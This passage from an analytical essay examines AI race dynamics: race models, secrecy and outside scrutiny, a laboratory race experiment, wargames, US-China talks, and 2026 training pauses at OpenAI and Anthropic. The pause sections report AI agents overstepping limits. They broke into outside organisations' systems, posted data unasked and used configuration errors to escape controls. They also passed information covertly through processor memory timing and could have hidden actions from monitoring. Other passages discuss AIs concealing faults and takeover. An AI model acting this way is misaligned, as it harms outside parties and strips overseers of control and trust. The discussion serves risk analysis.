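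A lag in detecting cheating can give firms a reason to cheat. In one of the paper's illustrations, a firm's own development raises its profit at rate 2, its rival's development lowers it at rate 1, the firms discount the future at rate 3, and safety research moves at half speed. If we add a constant hazard of 0.8 whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit. Cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival detects it immediately, so neither firm cheats. If the rival never detects it, cheating is worth 0.43, and the firms can't sustain pacing.

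The effect of a lag in detecting cheating depends on the level of risk. If the risk is low, firms won't keep to a safe pace however quickly they can detect cheating. If it is high, they can sustain a safe pace at any lag, since neither gains by speeding up while the other doesn't. At intermediate levels, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so openness about capability can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

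The two models give different results on openness, largely because developers learn different things about their rivals. In the 2013 model, a team learns a fixed fact about its rival, and if the gap between them is small, the leader must skimp on safety to stay ahead. In the 2026 model, a firm learns how its rival is behaving and can punish it for speeding up. The 2026 race also has no end, so a firm that holds back keeps earning and has that income to protect, whereas only one team can win in the 2013 model. Close competition is therefore dangerous in the 2013 model but favors cooperation in the 2026 model. Real companies can watch and respond to each other, as in the 2026 model, but their leaders may still believe that whoever finishes first will win everything.

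*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that a system poses no risk until the firm deploys it. This is a large simplification when the danger is a takeover, since a misaligned AI could act against its developer from inside the company before deployment. Secrecy would then hide an existing danger as well as the firm's lead over its rivals.

Faster detection of a rival's stop can make it easier or harder for both firms to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can never restart once they stop. They find that slow news of a rival's stop can sustain an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. No such equilibrium exists if each firm immediately sees when the other stops. But with better monitoring, a firm also gives up less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. If each firm has only moderate confidence that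 the other is rational, a partial improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though a further improvement can restore it.

These results support letting developers see each other's internal progress promptly and reliably. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. These evaluators could report how capable a system is without telling rivals how to build it.

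### Sharing the research itself

Publishing research goes further, because it can help rivals catch up. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain from moving faster. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's systems, so the lab would bear all the extra danger it created. The labs would slow down to the pace that a common rule would have set.

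Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down or limited its AI's performance.

Gan's result depends on complete and immediate sharing, and he says that real releases fall short of this. Labs publish late and withhold some findings. If they share enough to stay close but not enough to remove the advantage of being first, they may create the tight race that Bostrom fears. Foreign rivals can also use published findings without publishing their own. More openness about research could therefore worsen a race at first, even if complete sharing would ease it.

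### Outside scrutiny of a closed project

The second kind of secrecy has a more predictable effect on safety, because fewer people can look for faults. Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people in a secret AGI project would be assigned to check whether its systems were aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The project would invite few outside experts, because each one could leak information.

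He expects the government to be involved because the project's leaders would want protection from whistleblowers. A president who already knew about the project and considered its secrecy vital would be more likely to treat an employee who exposed it as a traitor than as someone with a safety concern. National rivalry makes this worse because the officials who could shut down the project would also be trying to keep it from China.

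The people left to judge the system might also judge it poorly, because they would have approved its training methods and would want to believe that they had not taken a huge risk. Their mistakes would matter most if the system was trying to hide its faults. Kokotajlo puts failures in which an AI tries to stop people noticing and fixing the problem in a separate category. He thinks a single such failure could be catastrophic once AI systems are broadly more capable than their developers and have extensive permissions.

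Kokotajlo would instead give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the systems a company is using internally. The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its systems do not endanger the public, and let its employees criticise it openly. He estimates that such measures would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. That is a guess, and more people will not necessarily find more faults. If a system can recognise a test and behave well during it, ten thousand researchers running similar tests may all be falsely reassured. Outsiders help most when they try methods the company hadn't thought of, or say things its employees would prefer not to say.

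A closed project also escapes public debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a race encourages secrecy because developers don't want competitors to copy their ideas, while the public needs transparency to hold developers to account. Laws and international agreements take time even when people know what is going on, so if the public learns about a dangerous system only months after it exists, much of the time to make them has already gone.

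Rivalry can also weaken legal requirements for outside scrutiny. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies cite the race with China to argue against safety oversight. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The moratorium did not become law, but it would have removed much of the states' power to require disclosures that companies did not want to make.

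Even good scrutiny achieves little if nobody can act on the findings. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that tests for dangerous capabilities and bad goals are valuable mainly because a developer can respond by stopping or changing course. A developer racing a rival may feel unable to do either. It could let in every outside researcher who asked, learn that its system was probably misaligned, and still continue because its rival was only two months behind.

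### Theft, spies and the case for a closed project

The best reason to close a project to outsiders is that they might steal its work. If a careful developer is ahead and a careless one obtains its model's weights, the careless developer may be the first to build a takeover-capable system. In that case, secrecy and security would make misalignment less likely. This argument depends on the developer in the lead really being more careful, and the people running any project are likely to think that they are.

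Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reviewed security at AI companies in 2025 and found it too weak to rule out such a theft. They cite a five-level scale on which security at the highest level would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most judgements put the companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in an interview how plausible it was that China would steal a leading American company's weights, and he answered "Quite plausible."

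Outside access also creates security problems. A rival may be able to train its own system on a better system's answers to ordinary users, a technique called distillation. Some companies have already accused competitors of doing this. If thousands of researchers had access to an unreleased model, rivals would have more chances to try distillation. Companies could monitor the researchers, as Kokotajlo proposes, but would probably not catch everyone.

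Secrecy may not stop China, the rival that matters most, from learning what an American AI project is doing. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn what an American project is doing even if the American public does not. If he is right, a company that publishes its safety case may tell Chinese intelligence little that it doesn't already know.

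This argument is stronger for states than for companies. An American AI company is unlikely to have a spy service as good as China's, so it might still learn something useful from a competitor's announcement and speed up. Spies who report that a rival has reached a milestone may frighten their government, but they do not give it a working copy of the model. A project can therefore have good reason to guard its weights even if it can't keep its existence secret.

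Abiri gives another reason to doubt that secrecy protects a lead for long. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures don't show why the gap shrank. Chinese developers may have copied American work or made the same advances independently, and secrecy would have slowed only the copying.

Kokotajlo settles on a compromise in which a company keeps the weights secure but tells the public what its latest systems can do and why it believes they are safe. Bostrom similarly considers openness about safety measures and an AI's goals plausibly good for both present and future generations, but he is much more doubtful about openness on source code and science.

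Keeping to that line will not always be possible. A test of whether a system can break into other computers is evidence about both its safety and its military value. A company that published the full results would inform its rivals as well as reassure or alarm the public. It could show the results to a few trusted outsiders instead, but then a small group would again be judging the risk for everybody else.

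### The Manhattan Project

People who discuss secret AGI projects often cite the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Kokotajlo says that the project hid from Congress partly because it feared losing its funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He gives no source for this, but if he is right, secrecy worked better against the project's own overseers than against its future rival. An AI project with the same record would lose outside scrutiny and gain little protection from its rivals.

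Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists in the bomb programme worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. The public did not know that a small group was settling a question on which everyone's survival depended. The test went ahead in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. In this instance secrecy removed a check on the decision without causing a disaster.

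The physicists could also rely on well-tested laws of nature, which a small group of experts can apply about as well as a large one. As Kokotajlo points out, AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a system will acquire in training, and they cannot yet reliably measure those goals afterwards. An AI project deciding whether its system was safe would therefore have to rely more on debate than the physicists did, and less on calculation, so it would lose more by excluding outsiders.

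## What experiments and developers' conduct show about haste

The race models assume that developers weigh risks and rewards exactly as the equations specify, but real people may be more careful or more reckless. Some evidence of how people behave comes from a laboratory race played for money, and from games in which participants acted as AI companies and governments. More comes from 2026, when leading developers had to decide several times whether to stop work on systems that had misbehaved.

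### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

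Players also earned a little in every round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe during the race might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the race did not face this risk.

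Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90% and the race lasts nine rounds, which is the expected length. Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, runs a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie, run a 90% risk each and can expect about 7 units each. As in the 2013 model, each player gains by edging ahead of a careful rival, but both do badly when neither is careful.

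Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and neither held up. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. It didn't. They added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe about 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper has this difference the wrong way round, but the averages and the regressions point the same way.)

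An unplanned analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 participants in 172 pairs made after the first round. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If a player who had last chosen Safe had an even chance of switching to Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, that chance would be about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. When both players had last chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead made that player less likely to choose Unsafe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower an even chance to about 43%.

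The paper's title overstates what this analysis found. Being ahead was associated with more careful play only in some situations. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis, which assumed that a lead had the same effect whatever the players had just done, found that players who were ahead were if anything a little less careful, partly because choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead. The copying result is more robust, but it also shrinks, to 0.282 (p = 0.057), in the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered. Together, these results only weakly support the idea in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a competitor slightly behind is most tempted to cut corners.

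The experiment also can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every player had a rival and every race had the same prize. Players might have chosen Unsafe quite often even without a rival, since it paid more in each round.

Reckless players in the laboratory also risked only their own winnings, whereas a company that loses control of a takeover-capable system endangers everyone, including careful competitors. People might behave better when other people's lives are at stake, or they might behave worse, because a company gains little from its own precautions if a careless rival can destroy it anyway. An experiment in which players share the disaster could help settle this, but the prize would probably need to be larger than £2.

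### Games about an AI race

In the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An expert in structured interviews asked the three senior facilitators what players kept doing, and their answers yielded twelve recurring patterns.

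Technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments made policy slowly, mostly in reaction to events. The players then tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI.

Players did sometimes agree to slow down and focus on safety, but usually only after governments had nationalised companies or partnered with them, and even then deception was common. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the games. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

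The facilitators became much more worried that a race could cause a direct military conflict, and they came to see an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success. In terms of the 2013 model, such a guarantee would lower enmity, because a country that expects to keep its independence has less to fear from coming second. The facilitators also found that several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. If that happened in reality, the prize for finishing first might be smaller than in models with a single winner.

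These games are weaker evidence about haste than they may seem. The designers wrote the game to resemble a race, so it can't show that a race would arise. They also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players in later years arrived knowing more about those risks, so some may have acted out scenarios they had already read about. The patterns come from the memories of three people who had spent four years running the game. The game is better at revealing problems that a treaty would face, such as cheating, than at measuring how often a real company would neglect safety.

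Experts also consider competition dangerous. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual, and thought practical safeguards could reduce this to 10% or less. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than an AI takeover. The survey also measures what experts believe, and many of them have presumably read the same race models.

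### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition explains this decision better than it explains any other that companies made in 2026, because Anthropic made the condition depend on its competitors. The decision resembles the 2013 model with public information, in which the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Anthropic might not have been thinking mainly of profit, since a company that cared only about safety could also see little point in stopping while a less careful one carried on. In either case, its closest competitors are other American companies, so commercial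 competition explains the decision more directly than rivalry with China does.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, and announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic was therefore more willing to pause after a real incident than the February policy change might suggest.

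OpenAI paused again in September, hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026). In one, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. In another, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this.

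A different incident may have been the immediate cause of the pause. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* traces it to 20 September, when OpenAI noticed that its agents could use software bugs and configuration errors to get around its controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) similarly reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

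OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. In one test, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages to practise on. It says this is the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. The restriction may make training less realistic, in which case OpenAI has accepted a lasting drawback.

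OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused because their systems had attacked outsiders. Rivalry doesn't explain the pause, since stopping lets competitors catch up. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technology experts to slow down. Customers could also see that the systems weren't safe. The companies' leaders may also have been frightened by what their systems had done. Outside pressure and fear would have led to much the same pause, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

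A harder test would be a fault that only a company's own staff knew about, with a competitor close behind. The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Delaying a finished product costs money, so this is better evidence of care than a promise would be. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for agents that did this. The decision would be stronger evidence of care if the model had passed its tests and researchers had only privately suspected that it was hiding its goals.

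The pauses were also short. In Gan's model, racing labs get through the dangerous period more than four years sooner than labs under a common rule. A pause of days or weeks closes very little of that gap. It may be long enough to repair a particular fault, but these pauses may not have been. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

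Condon also notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The race models would lead us to expect this from leaders who fear the race but can't leave it. But a leader who expected no slowdown would also lose little by calling for one. The companies' conduct so far fits either explanation, because each has paused for its own incidents and then gone back to work.

### The American government's response

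President Trump rejected a slowdown. He told reporters in September that the United States was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead, so it was not going to be "putting on brakes". If we take him at his word, rivalry between states explains the decision.

That explanation may be incomplete. Condon reports that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown, and someone who thinks the danger is small will see little reason to slow down, with or without a rival. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November he went further and opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good". ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) A large lead doesn't obviously call for haste either, since some people argue that it leaves time for safety.

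Companies have also encouraged the government to see AI development as a race. In 2025 OpenAI warned it of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. Abiri argues that the case for deregulation persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, commercial competition could be driving a policy that officials defend on national security grounds. The officials may still be sincere, and the companies may believe the warnings they profit from.

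The voluntary White House accord of September, on controls and audits, looks more like a response to the summer's incidents. A company worried about its competitors risks less by making a promise that they also make than by making one alone. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, so it let the government respond without trying to slow development.

Some people in industry and Congress have continued to ask for more. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that humans might lose control of superintelligence and that AI researchers would have to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, reposted the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues note that in August Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the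 importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down geopolitical rivals.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have cooperated a little despite their rivalry. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI".

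The channel could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, China might well think the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing otherwise. A hotline gives officials someone to call, but that person might not believe them. Before the leaders met again in November, it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer at each end.

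None of this slows development. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the November meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange might make a given level of haste less dangerous, as better safety techniques do in the race models. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, so it would be difficult to hold either government to it.

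The two governments may be holding these talks more out of fear of accidents than out of trust in each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, says Trump's confidence in an American lead also gives him more room to approve such discussions. If so, that confidence has made him more willing to talk to China without making him more willing to slow down at home. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

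### Whether China is racing

State rivalry could explain American haste even if China were not racing, as long as Americans believed it was. That belief is common. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a race is under way, for reasons that concern both countries.

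Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race in China, and they find that China does not talk or act in public as though it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign danger.

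They point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on exports of advanced chips. It has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This suggests that the US government is not determined to win a race to superintelligence, though the influence of chip companies could also explain the decision.

This argument's main weakness is that it relies on what China does in public. A government that had decided to race might keep quiet about it, as Kokotajlo expects an American project to do. There is also some evidence against the argument. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

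Liao's point is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because China can compete hard over military AI, chips and commercial products without trying to build a superintelligence before anyone else. The race to superintelligence matters more for takeover risk because it most directly affects how carefully people build the first systems capable of takeover. There is little public evidence that China is in that race. There is much better evidence that leading American companies compete with each other, and Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that competition between them is enough to weaken a commitment to safety.

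The remedy depends on which of these is driving the haste. If the race is mainly between American companies, Congress could slow it without Beijing's consent by passing a rule that binds them all. If a Chinese project were close behind, the same rule might let it take the lead. Politicians who can't tell which is true will be tempted to assume that a Chinese project is close behind.

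## How conflict changes whether and when dangerous systems are built

Conflict can speed up or delay the building of the first takeover-capable system. Fear of a rival leads governments and companies to spend more on AI and makes them less willing to agree to stop. It also gives them reasons to cut off the rival's chips, sabotage its projects or go to war, any of which could delay development. These effects mostly change B, the probability that someone builds such a system within a given period. They can also change M, because developers may use extra time to work on alignment.

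In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP, and they think several companies are already financing similar projects to build superintelligence. Commercial competition would have attracted much of this money anyway, so it is hard to say how much national rivalry has added. Rivalry's effect on agreements to restrict development is clearer. After a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment.

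Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that even a joint halt would last. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he contrasts it with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left each side with so many thousands of warheads that secretly building more would have given little advantage. Cheating could have been decisive if both sides had disarmed completely. He thinks a halt just short of superintelligence would carry that same risk, because a few months of secret work might decide the contest.

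### Export controls and a war over Taiwan

American limits on chip exports slow Chinese projects. They delay the first dangerous system only if a Chinese project would otherwise have built it. If an American company is going to be first, the limits widen its lead but barely change the date.

The limits may not slow China much either. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Chinese AI chips gave a third to a half of the performance per dollar of equivalent Nvidia chips. But manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's price, and chips made up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would raise the cost of a data centre by at most about a quarter. He was less sure that China could make enough chips.

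A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would probably slow AI development in both the United States and China rather than stop it, unless the war also destroyed their data centres. Aschenbrenner compares the concentration of advanced chip production in Taiwan to most of the world's uranium lying in Berlin in 1960. Losing that production would cut off new chips, but existing data centres could keep running and researchers could keep improving their algorithms. Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to such improvements.

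A war over Taiwan could also change who builds the first dangerous system. China can already make less advanced chips at home, while the American chip supply would depend on how much production the United States had moved out of Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making chips in America partly for this reason. That would protect American supplies, but it would also shorten any delay the war caused in building dangerous systems.

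### The case for a healthy lead

Many people who worry about losing control of AI still want their own side to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner gives the best-known argument for this, which has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage to whoever has it, and a lead of months might be enough.
2. Keeping it under control may require a pause of perhaps six months at a critical moment, or moving much of the available computing power to alignment research.
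3. A developer with a two-month lead can't afford this, but one with a two-year lead can.
4. The United States and its allies would be more careful than China.
5. No treaty would hold while the race was close.

He concludes that the democracies should build up a long lead and "cash in" part of it for safety. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

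If a race is going to happen anyway, a careful developer with a two-year lead is less dangerous than two evenly matched developers. This fits the 2013 race model with public information, in which the leader's safety level rises with its lead.

But a leader that can slow down may not do so. If a few months could decide the contest, the leader has a strong reason to finish first and worry about safety afterwards. The United States could also be two years ahead of China while its own companies were only months ahead of each other. No single company could then slow down for two years without falling behind the others, unless the government made all of them wait.

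Roussel and colleagues model what happens if the leader does slow down. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If the leader is far enough ahead and fears catastrophe enough, it pauses, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But the state behind may then race, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake, so a dangerous project can continue even when the leader pauses. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

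We can use their 15% figure to calculate how much the trailing state would have to fear a catastrophe before it gave up. If the state values a safe win at 1, a loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −C, racing and overtaking the leader is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. This is better than losing unless C is above about 5.7, so the state would give up only if it considered a catastrophe almost six times as bad as a win is good. If losing were worth 0.3, perhaps because the winner shared some of the benefits, the state would give up once C passed about 3.7.

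Aschenbrenner's offer to China would help in the same way, but he wants to make it only after the race is effectively over. In this calculation, the offer reduces the danger only if the trailing state believes in it while still deciding whether to race.

Trying to gain a lead can also make the rival speed up. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a struggle for national survival helps create the dangerous world it describes. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and starts a crash programme that saves it six months. If this frightens China into a programme that saves it ten, the American lead falls to eight months and both countries finish sooner.

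Aschenbrenner thinks China will make an all-out effort to build superintelligence even if the United States holds back, once it sees AI automating software engineering and earning enormous sums. But there is little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence yet, so an American crash programme could still affect what China does.

The objection is much weaker against the measure Aschenbrenner considers most urgent, which is to stop China stealing American algorithms and model weights. Unlike building bigger data centres, better security preserves a lead without speeding up the leader, so it gives the leader more time to work on safety without bringing the first dangerous system forward.

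### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state's rivals would let it gain such a lead. A state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may use the AI to dominate them, or it may lose control of the AI, which may then kill everyone. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it finishes.

States would also have several ways to sabotage a rival's AI project. Hackers or insiders could tamper with training data or model weights. Attacks on power or cooling could shut down a data centre, and a missile could destroy it. A state could build its data centre deep underground, but that would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage its project, none has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence.

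Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack, and they think it already exists. They particularly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs design their own successors. They think attempting this at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. If deterrence works as they describe, hostility between states makes a takeover less likely by stopping anyone from taking the most dangerous step.

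Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can detect the dangerous step in time to interrupt it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, discusses this problem in the institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) in relation to an earlier proposal to enforce a ban on AI development with airstrikes. That proposal also assumes that there is some level of progress other states can watch for and interrupt early enough.

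A government may have no clear point at which to attack a rival's AI project, because AI might do only a little more of the research each month. Rendall and colleagues think that AI's large role in programming the next generation of AI may already be the start of an intelligence explosion. If the government attacked too early, it would be attacking an ordinary business, but if it waited too long, the dangerous system might already exist.

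Governments might also fail to see the danger. Abecassis doubts that states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures, as do Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja disagree in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They expect national security officials to understand the stakes, and add that an uncontrolled recursion would alarm even the allies of the state that started it.

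A government that understood the danger might still be unwilling to attack a nuclear-armed rival. Rendall and colleagues cite Wildeford and Delaney for this point, and a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then, however, an attack might come too late.

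Secret sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is a poor deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable, so a developer may mistake an attack for bad luck and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that each side must know the other is ready to attack. Sabotage could also make misalignment more likely. If hackers corrupt a model's training data and the developer doesn't notice, it may continue with a system it understands even less than before.

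Sabotage therefore seems more likely to delay a particular project than to deter states from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stalemate to last for decades. They hope states that want the benefits of more capable AI will use the time to agree on inspections.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions used to argue for a race to build superintelligence: that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if both are true, a race is too dangerous to be worth starting.

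A race to build superintelligence could lead to war, because a rational rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to the leader's project would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there is no race. The leader might keep its project secret, but data centres on that scale are very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is close and nobody has time for safety. A rival might also keep up by stealing the leader's work, and if it can't, it may decide to attack.

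Their argument about loss of control also starts from the decisive advantage. The first builder could probably gain such an advantage only if progress were extremely fast, because otherwise other states would have time to catch up or intervene. Existing methods of control may stop working as systems become much more capable, and fast progress leaves little time to develop new ones. A race leaves even less time. If a system can defeat the armed forces of every great power, losing control of it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other.

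Katzke and Futerman add that even a state that kept control of its AI system might lose its democracy to the few people in charge of it. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did.

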